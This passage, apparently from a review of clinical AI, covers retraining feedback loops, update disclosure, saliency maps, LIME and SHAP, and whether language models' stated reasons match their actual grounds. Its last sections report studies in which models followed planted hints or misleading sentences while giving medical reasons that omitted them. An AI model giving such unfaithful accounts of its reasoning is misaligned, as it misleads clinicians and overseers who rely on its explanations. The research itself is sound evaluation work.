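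In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated how acting on a model's predictions changes the data later used to retrain it. They used records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They set a model to identify 90 percent of the patients who would die. After one round of retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9 to 39 percent. Using one model could also make another less accurate, because treatment prompted by predictions of kidney injury changed the data for predicting death. These results depend on assumptions about how often clinicians follow alerts and how well treatment works, so they don't establish how often such effects occur in practice.

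Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The criteria for sepsis in the Epic study include a culture and antibiotics. A false alarm may lead a doctor to order both, and if the patient has organ failure for some other reason, the record will then show sepsis and the alert will count as correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* acknowledges that this may have inflated its results. It gives two reasons to think the effect was small. Recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the second version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because alerts from the first version could already have affected both the earlier rates and the past records on which each health system tuned its copy of the second version.

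Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a more harmful loop in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, published in 2025. If a model predicts that some patients will do badly regardless of treatment, doctors may withhold a demanding treatment from them. If the treatment would have worked, these patients do badly because of the prediction, and the model appears to have been right, so a hospital that checked only its accuracy would see no problem.

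Calibration can mislead in the same way. In the example, the original model predicted a 30 percent risk, but the alerts prevented half of the events, so only 15 percent of patients had one. Someone monitoring the model might conclude that it had started to overestimate the risk. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare what happens to patients with and without it.

### How often models change

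Models could adjust their weights after every patient, but few clinical products appear to learn during use. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration observed that the AI-based medical software it had authorized typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. The first version of Epic's model has fixed weights, and more than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025. The second version learns from a hospital's past records before the hospital starts using it. A conversation with a language model doesn't normally change the model's weights, although the company may use stored conversations to train a later version.

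Most models therefore change in steps, when someone retrains or replaces them. The people responsible can record the date of each change and compare the versions, which would be much harder if the model changed with every patient. But these changes can surprise clinicians.

### Update opacity

In 2025, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for unexplained differences between a model's old and new answers to the same input.

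*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that updates do harm mainly by undermining clinicians' experience with a system. Doctors who have used a model for months learn when to trust it and which warnings to discount, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without anyone noticing. In the paper's invented example, software recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist center, or wait and reassess. New firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images slightly, so the company retrains the model on recent cases. The model's overall accuracy improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its recommendations in borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often.

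Outputs can also differ between hospitals that use what looks like the same product. Hatherley calls this synchronic variation, as opposed to diachronic variation, which occurs over time. Epic's second version is an example, because each health system tuned its own copy. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need one of 37. A doctor who moved from Michigan to Emory and saw a score of 30 could easily be more alarmed than the local results justified. Differences between the two systems' patients probably contribute to this gap, along with the tuning.

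Telling clinicians about every update would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only material changes, meaning those large enough to affect how people should rely on the system. The company would choose a set of measurements, such as accuracy, stability across groups of patients and data quality, and record them when the system goes into use, at time t₀. After each later update, at time tᵢ, it would measure them again and apply a rule:

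disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m is the list of measurements, Δ measures how far apart two lists are, and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. The simplest Δ adds up the absolute differences. The rule covers updates that leave the system within its approved limits; larger changes may require a new legal assessment. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short notice that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from earlier ones, and could tap it for details. Auditors would get a full technical record.

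The rule can detect only changes in what the company measures. Suppose the stroke model's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.91, while the share of patients over 75 whom it recommends for transfer rises from 0.40 to 0.52. With a threshold of 0.10, a company that measures both gets a total difference of 0.13 and has to disclose the update, but a company that measures only accuracy gets 0.01 and doesn't have to.

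The rule can also miss changes because it compares each update with the original system. If one update changes the model's behavior and a later one changes it back, the later version matches the original. The rule then requires no notice, even for doctors who had adapted to the version in between. Comparing each update with the last version that doctors knew about would fix this.

Doctors can learn from such a notice what changed across a group of patients, but not why the model now recommends transfer for the 80-year-old in front of them, or whether it would have done so last month. A hospital can answer the second question by keeping the old version and running the patient's data through both. The four health systems in the Epic study had the means to do this because they kept calculating the first version's scores in the background after the second version took over the alerts.

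## Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP: explanations computed after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate method after the model has run. The method leaves the model unchanged, so a hospital can apply it to a network it already uses. For a sepsis score, the explanation is usually a list of the chart entries that raised or lowered the score most. For an X-ray, it is usually a saliency map, which colors the regions that mattered most to the output.

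An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what determined the output. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, expect a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A map can be plausible without being faithful. If a network detects COVID-19 from the letter in the corner of the film, a map that highlights the lungs looks sensible but is wrong, because a faithful map would highlight the letter, even though that makes no medical sense.

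### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency map reuses the mathematics of training. Training calculates how the loss would change if a weight changed. A saliency map keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the output, f, would change if an input changed:

saliency of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A large value in a saliency map means that making the pixel slightly brighter would change the score quickly. The map can mislead when the network is very confident, because a sigmoid is almost flat near 1 and every pixel may have a slope close to zero, including those that made the network confident. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one.

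Hospital products and research papers more often use *Grad-CAM* (2016), which works on the last layer that still has a spatial layout. By that stage, the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid and holds many versions of it, called channels. Each channel has high values where some learned pattern appears. The calculation has two steps:

- αₖ = the average over the grid of ∂y/∂Aₖ
- map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

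Here y is the score for a finding such as pneumonia, Aₖ is channel k, and αₖ measures how strongly the score depends on that channel. The second step adds up the channels, each weighted by its αₖ, and drops the places that count against the finding.

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which hides how coarse the grid is. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a network that turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into a grid of 10 by 10, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. They also point out that in networks of this type, the map's values before ReLU add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map spreads the score over the image.

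### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making many altered copies of a case, each with some features removed, and running the model on all of them. LIME then looks for a simple model, g, that imitates the real one, f, on those copies:

explanation = the g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

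L measures the error of the imitation, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case, and Ω penalizes complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights are the explanation. For images, the features are patches that the software can gray out.

The two-input sepsis network from earlier is small enough to do this by hand. A patient with raised lactate (x1) and a raised heart rate (x2) has a risk of 0.73. Removing the heart rate gives 0.27, removing the lactate gives 0.12, and removing both gives 0.12. If each missing sign halves a copy's weight, the best fit is:

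risk ≈ −0.09 + 0.46x1 + 0.31x2

This formula gives the patient a risk of 0.68 instead of 0.73, and it gives a patient with neither sign a negative risk. No weighted sum can fit all four cases, because the effect of heart rate depends on lactate. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest reporting the fit's error with the explanation, which would at least warn the doctor when the fit is poor.

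### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which someone could add the features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. With two features there are only the two orders worked through earlier, each with a weight of one half. Measured against a patient with neither sign, whose risk is 0.12, the values are:

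- lactate: ½ × (0.27 − 0.12) + ½ × (0.73 − 0.12) = 0.38
- heart rate: ½ × (0.12 − 0.12) + ½ × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.23

Together they account for the whole difference between 0.12 and 0.73. Now take a different model, which simply adds the signs up:

risk = 0.12 + 0.38x1 + 0.23x2

For a patient with both signs, this model gives the same risk and has the same Shapley values. It treats other patients differently:

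| Signs present | Network | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Raised lactate only | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Raised heart rate only | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A doctor who reads "lactate +0.38, heart rate +0.23" can't tell whether the additive model or the network produced the score. This matters if the next patient has only a fast heart rate, because the additive model gives that patient a score of 0.35 and the network gives 0.12.

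Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties: the values add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. But this result holds only after someone has decided what the model's output is when features are absent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, and a network trained on complete records has no natural output for that case.

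Suppose half of a hospital's patients have both signs and the other half have neither. Lundberg and Lee define the output with some features absent as the average output for patients who share the known values. Under this definition, each sign gets 0.15, because knowing one sign is enough to know the other. To make the calculation easier, they also allow an approximation that treats the features as independent. This approximation runs the network on combinations of signs that no patient in this hospital has, and it gives lactate 0.25 and heart rate 0.17. The scores differ for the same patient and network only because the convention for absent features has changed.

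### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different.

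Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines objects. For integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one photograph stayed visible after much of the network was random, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all relation to the original.

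In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the images, even though these networks had learned no real connection between images and labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing isn't strong evidence for a method either, because a map can depend on the weights and still explain a particular output poorly.

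### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how closely human experts agree. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the outlines was 26.6 percent worse than the second group's. The hottest point on its map fell inside the outline 29.4 percent less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 percent, while for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) Grad-CAM beat the radiologists.

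These figures don't measure faithfulness. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7 percent of the time. Grad-CAM may have failed to find the pixels the network used, or the network may have recognized something that goes with having a device, in which case the map was right. Saporta and colleagues say they can't easily separate the two explanations.

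In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a hospital could use a heat map to detect that a particular output is wrong. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on new images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images that radiologists had also marked, the hottest point of the better network's map was in the right place for 57.5 percent of findings, compared with 88.8 percent for the radiologists.

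The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

concentration = (share of the map inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest fills half of the image and contains 80 percent of the map, the concentration is 1.6. That was about the typical value for one of the networks, both when it was right to report a finding and when it was wrong. Concentration distinguished right from wrong reports with AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.62, while the network's own confidence did somewhat better, at 0.61 to 0.69. Adding concentration to a warning system based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made one network's warnings worse.

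The measure is crude because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as well concentrated, although a radiologist would notice the mistake. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists would use the maps. But most false findings came with a map that was in the chest, so that location alone is not enough to show that a finding is correct.

### Deleting what the explanation marks

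A more direct test of faithfulness removes the regions that an explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If they mattered, the model's confidence should drop quickly. The difficulty is how to remove part of an image. Poolpol and colleagues tried several ways on a network that classifies breast MRI scans, and scored each explanation by how high confidence stayed as regions disappeared, so lower is better:

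| Way of removing regions | Grad-CAM's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Painting them black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| Making the network ignore them | 0.336 | 0.512 |

When the researchers painted regions black, Grad-CAM looked hardly better than chance. When they made the network ignore the regions instead, Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance. The ranking of the methods also depended on how the regions were removed. Black patches are unlike anything in the training scans, so they probably disrupt the network wherever they are. These results come from 116 test scans and a network that was right only 57 percent of the time, but the problem affects any test that replaces part of an image.

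Heat maps from language models that read images have done worse. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided chest X-rays into small squares, hid each in turn, and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. They compared these shifts with the model's attention, the internal weighting that products often display as a heat map. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, squares with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second dataset the correlations were about 0.06. Another model's attention matched better, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so a heat map could explain little about its answers.

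Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed their tests, but the contrast with MedGemma is less sharp than they suggest. One classifier's map peaked inside the radiologists' outline in 37.5 percent of cases, and some of MedGemma's maps matched or exceeded that rate.

### When methods disagree

The methods give different answers even for the two-input network. For the patient with both signs, the Shapley values are 0.38 for lactate and 0.23 for heart rate, while LIME gives 0.46 and 0.31. The gradient is 0.59 for both, if the software follows the usual convention that ReLU has a slope of zero at zero. All these results are valid, but the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, whereas the other two methods measure the effect of removing it.

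Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Few of them minded differences in the numbers. They minded when methods picked different top features, put them in a different order, or disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the score. The simplest of the researchers' measures is:

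agreement = (features in the top k of both explanations) / k

Researchers compared six explanation methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and everyday photographs. The explanations differed more for text than for the data on defendants and loans. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95 percent of their top patches, while two gradient methods had almost no pixel-level correlation. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

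None of these data were medical, but *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Da Silva, 2026) makes a similar comparison. It applies LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and a refinement called Grad-CAM++ to three networks that detect breast cancer cells in slides of lymph nodes. Grad-CAM++ matched pathologists' outlines best, with an overlap of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. SHAP did best on the deletion test, scoring 0.61 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++.

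Reports of this study in August exaggerated the conflict. According to Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), the tools "cannot agree on what matters most", but the maps from different methods overlapped by 0.52 to 0.71 on a similar scale. SHAP's match with the pathologists was 0.46, which was not significantly different from Grad-CAM++'s in da Silva's own test. The deletion test replaced pixels with the image's average color, so Poolpol and colleagues' warning also applies to SHAP's narrow lead.

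Da Silva proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods mark. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement is reassuring when the methods work on different principles, but they can still share an error. In the two-input example, SHAP and LIME both rank lactate first and give heart rate a separate positive weight, and neither shows that heart rate has no effect without lactate.

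### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the case that gets a different output. For the patient with both signs, removing the fast heart rate lowers the network's risk estimate from 0.73 to 0.27. The same change would lower the additive model's estimate only to 0.50, so this kind of explanation can distinguish two models that have identical Shapley values.

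Removing a finding from a photograph is harder and takes a second network that redraws the image, like the one Lang and colleagues used. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues used such a network to study five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They generated pairs of images that looked alike but received different predictions, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. Some of the differences were in features dermatologists use themselves, such as the lesion's pigment pattern, but others were in the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance of the photograph, which shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

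Altering the image with a second network gives better evidence than a heat map in two ways. The altered image goes through the actual classifier, so the change in output is measured rather than estimated. The dermatologists could also name what changed, which a heat map can't show. However, the second network often changes several features at once, and someone then has to change each one separately to find out which mattered. The method also can't reveal a cue that the network can't draw or that the dermatologists don't notice.

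### Whether approximate explanations are worth having

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations, but they also set out the case against them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who wants hospitals to use readable models instead, argues that such explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded much the same when they introduced LIME.

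Rudin's argument holds for explanations of a whole model but not for explanations of single outputs. The short summary of the two-input network given earlier is completely faithful, so a hospital could use it and throw the network away. A faithful account of one output can be far shorter than the model, as the large decision tree showed, and it can be right about one patient even if it is wrong about others. But a doctor looking at a SHAP chart cannot tell how far to trust it beyond the patient it describes.

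Boris Babic and colleagues call the understanding these methods provide "ersatz". They argue that the methods produce rationalizations, which satisfy clinicians' wish to question a system without helping them understand it. The criticism fits guided backpropagation in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but it is too harsh for Grad-CAM, which often marks regions that do affect the output.

A different objection, from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, is that even a correct account of how a model reached its output is no reason to believe the output. They also doubt that current methods can reassure anyone about an individual patient.

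Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations. They reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgments either, and that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. On their view, an approximate explanation can still help clinicians predict how a system will behave and check its outputs.

For prediction, they cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people anticipate how a model's output would change with its inputs. The tasks were predicting reoffending and types of forest, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about medicine. How well explanations help with prediction also depends on the model. A doctor who used the Shapley values above to predict the effect of slowing the patient's heart would subtract 0.23 from 0.73 and expect a risk of 0.50. This would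 be correct for the additive model, but the network's output is 0.27. If the software lets the doctor change the heart rate and rerun the model, the doctor can get the correct output without any explanation.

The claim that these explanations help people check a model holds up better for developers than for clinicians. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94 percent of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A developer who sees the same odd word in many explanations can remove it and retrain the model to see whether it mattered, so the explanations only have to be good enough to suggest what to test.

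Shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to find this way. Hatherley and colleagues mention a later study by Adebayo's team in which explanations could fail to reveal them. Finding a shortcut is harder still for a radiologist with one X-ray and one heat map, who has no other cases to compare and usually can't run a test. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a trial in which radiologists judged X-rays more accurately with heat maps than with the model's output alone. This suggests the maps can help, but radiologists could benefit from being directed to a suspicious region even if the network had based its output on something else.

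## Whether the reasons a language model states are its actual grounds

A clinician can ask a large language model why it recommended something, and the model will answer in fluent prose that is easier to follow than a heat map or a list of Shapley values. The model generates this explanation one token at a time, as it does all its text, and the explanation may be wrong about how the model reached its recommendation.

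### How a model writes an answer and its reasons

At each step, the network takes all the text so far and computes a score, z, for every token it could write next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Suppose a doctor asks whether to start antibiotics. The model writes "Yes" and then explains that the patient's lactate is high. The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. "Yes" was already part of the model's input when it wrote the explanation, and a high lactate is a likely thing to mention after recommending antibiotics, whether or not the lactate affected the answer. The explanation may still be accurate, because the network can draw on values it calculated while producing the answer, but the procedure doesn't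 guarantee that it is.

Models often answer hard questions better if they write out their reasoning first, which researchers call chain-of-thought. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe this in two steps:

- c ~ M(· | x)
- ŷ ~ M(· | x, c)

The model first generates a chain of reasoning from the question, then generates the answer from both the question and the chain. The chain can affect the answer but doesn't have to, because the model may be able to answer from the question alone.

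When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who inspected the model's internal features found it had also used something like a lookup table.

### Blacking out evidence and adding hints

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and for each step it quoted the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Blacking out a quotation changed the answer only 10 to 12 percent of the time.

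Afolabi and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that most of the stated reasons weren't needed to reach the answers. For ChatGPT, removals corrected the answer 31 percent of the time on questions it had got wrong and spoiled it 5 percent of the time on questions it had got right, but it had got only 8 questions wrong and 92 right. If every question had the same number of steps, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by almost two to one. All three models were slightly less accurate after the removals.

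In a second experiment, the researchers added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. This experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong option after the hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 80% | 51 of 100 |
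| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 85% | 0 of 100 |

Claude followed the hint about 80 percent of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions. A model isn't necessarily wrong to give weight to what a user says, but the explanations are a problem because they usually gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had produced. A doctor who asks "I think this is a pulmonary embolism, do you agree?" could get a list of supporting findings and not realize that the question had swayed the answer.

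### The newborn with a heart defect

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted the mentions of one concept at a time:

score = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts cited

The average score was 0.233, or slightly more than one concept in five.

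Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause all of these problems. It cited five concepts:

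| Concept cited | Answer after removal | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of blocked intestine | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Causal |

Bolla and colleagues call the two unused concepts post-hoc rationalizations. But the cleft palate and the heart defect both point to DiGeorge syndrome, so the model could have used both and still reached the same answer from the heart defect alone. It is also unclear what the researchers removed for the last two rows, because the case as printed doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome or underactive parathyroid glands, which are conclusions the model drew.

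The answer was unstable in any case. When the researchers reworded the question three times, one version led the model to choose a chromosome deletion instead. They describe the clinical content as identical, but the printed extract of that version mentions only "distinct facial features", so it may have lost the cleft palate. Across all the questions, rewording changed some models' answers as often as removing a concept did:

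| Model | Answers changed by removing a cited concept | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |

For GLM-4.7, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, the removal scores may therefore reflect little more than general instability. Such instability could also explain what Bolla and colleagues call a correctness paradox, in which wrong answers scored higher (0.398) than right ones (0.212). Models probably have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so any change to the question is more likely to alter them.

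The study also found that two models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time on average, but only 9 percent of all the concepts that either one cited appeared on both lists. For comparison, two lists of five concepts that share one concept overlap by 11 percent. When the researchers put the same question to the same model repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3 to 14 percent, so they varied about as much as the lists from different models. The low overlap between models therefore may not mean that they reached the same answers for different reasons.

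### Why a true reason can fail the test

Suppose a model recommends antibiotics whenever a patient has at least three of five warning signs, and says so. If a patient has all five, removing any one leaves four and the recommendation stands, so the explanation scores 0 out of 5. If another patient has exactly three, removing any one changes the recommendation, so the explanation scores 3 out of 3. The scores differ even though the model used the same rule and explained it truthfully both times.

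In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) object that the method used by Afolabi and colleagues, removing one step, can't distinguish an unnecessary reason from a redundant one. The problem appears in one of the study's own examples, about a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that the baby had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections.

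Removing a fact can also weaken an answer without changing it. If the probability of the chosen option falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the fact mattered, but the test records no effect. Low scores are therefore poor evidence that a model invented its reasons. Researchers could improve the test by measuring probabilities and removing facts in groups. Five facts have only 31 possible groups, though a question missing most of its facts no longer closely resembles the original.

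*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by checking whether the written reasoning changed too. The researchers made clinically meaningful edits to exam questions, such as reversing the severity of a condition or changing the patient's age. In 72.9 percent of cases, the written reasoning didn't reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", its reasoning still described the acute illness and it gave the same drug.

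That example is a clear failure, but many of the cases in the 72.9 percent may not be. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. In those cases, it was reasonable for the model to keep its answer and to leave out a patient's age if the age made no difference.

Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning itself, for instance by deleting steps or replacing a decisive word, and had the models continue from there. Accuracy barely changed, and it did not fall when the models answered without writing any reasoning. The models evidently did not need the written reasoning to answer these questions. However, most of the 14 models were small or old, and models might need the reasoning more on harder questions.

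### Similar patients, different reasoning

A doctor who has checked a model's reasoning for one patient might expect similar reasoning for another with a similar illness. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested this with 750 explanations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Another run of GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph linking findings to the diagnoses they supported or counted against. In one graph, the model starts with a 60 percent probability of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nodules and swollen lymph nodes then count against it, and the model switches to sarcoidosis.

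On a scale from 0 to 1, graphs for clinically similar cases had an average similarity of 0.475, compared with 0.472 for dissimilar cases. Two graphs extracted from the same explanation scored 0.825, so the measure could detect similarity. Graphs were also about as similar when two models were both right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484).

However, the measure depends almost entirely on the graphs' form. The findings and diagnoses that two graphs shared contributed only about 0.3 percent of the total. When Patel measured content alone, similar cases overlapped slightly more than dissimilar ones, but both figures were close to zero. Patel also had no explanations from doctors for comparison, and those may vary too. Even if the models' reasoning varies from case to case, each explanation could still accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

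### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought alone doesn't explain a model's answer. They call a chain faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and it discloses every critical factor. They used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought and found that 14 of the 35 medical ones relied on the chain as an account of the model's computation.

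Barez and colleagues give two reasons why a model's chain of thought diverges from its computation. A network performs many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of text. A network can also reach the same result by several routes. In one of their examples, a model wrote "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144, and it still answered 12 after researchers deleted that step. They count such a step as irrelevant, although it may describe one of the routes the model used.

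Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint tests behind many claims of unfaithfulness. They accept that chains of thought often leave out a hint that changed the answer, and found this in at least 80 percent of cases with three small models on general-knowledge questions. But they argue that such a chain may be incomplete without being false. In many of their experiments, replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of these cases, so some chains that didn't mention the hint still affected the answer.

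They also generated many chains for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one chain in 16 mentioned it reached almost 90 percent for one model. It stayed below 50 percent for the other two, and extra chains hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting. Even the best result is less reassuring than it sounds. If each chain mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 does is:

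1 − (1 − p)^16

This reaches 90 percent when p is only 0.13. A doctor who reads one explanation would then have a 13 percent chance of learning about the hint.

Barez and colleagues agree that hint tests can overstate the problem and that a faithful chain of thought need not report every calculation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an explanation may leave out. When a clinician asks why a model made a particular recommendation, an explanation that omits the deciding factor is seriously incomplete, even if the rest of it is true.

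As with heat maps, a language model's stated reasons can be compared with those of human experts, whose own explanations are often inaccurate. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, and that developers can inspect a model's internal values in a way that nobody may inspect a person's thoughts.

### Reasoning models

Newer models write a long reasoning trace before a shorter response. Companies usually withhold the full trace of their leading models, so a clinician sees only the response.

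In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either made a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option or simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the response mentioned the added sentence.

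| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a false claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response didn't mention the false claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response didn't mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 resisted the misleading sentence best, but its responses often didn't mention it. In some of these responses, the model had ignored the sentence. But when the sentence was a bare assertion, 61 to 88 percent of the responses that didn't mention it had adopted the wrong option. The traces of the two open models were much more informative and left out the misleading sentence in only 2 to 19 percent of cases.

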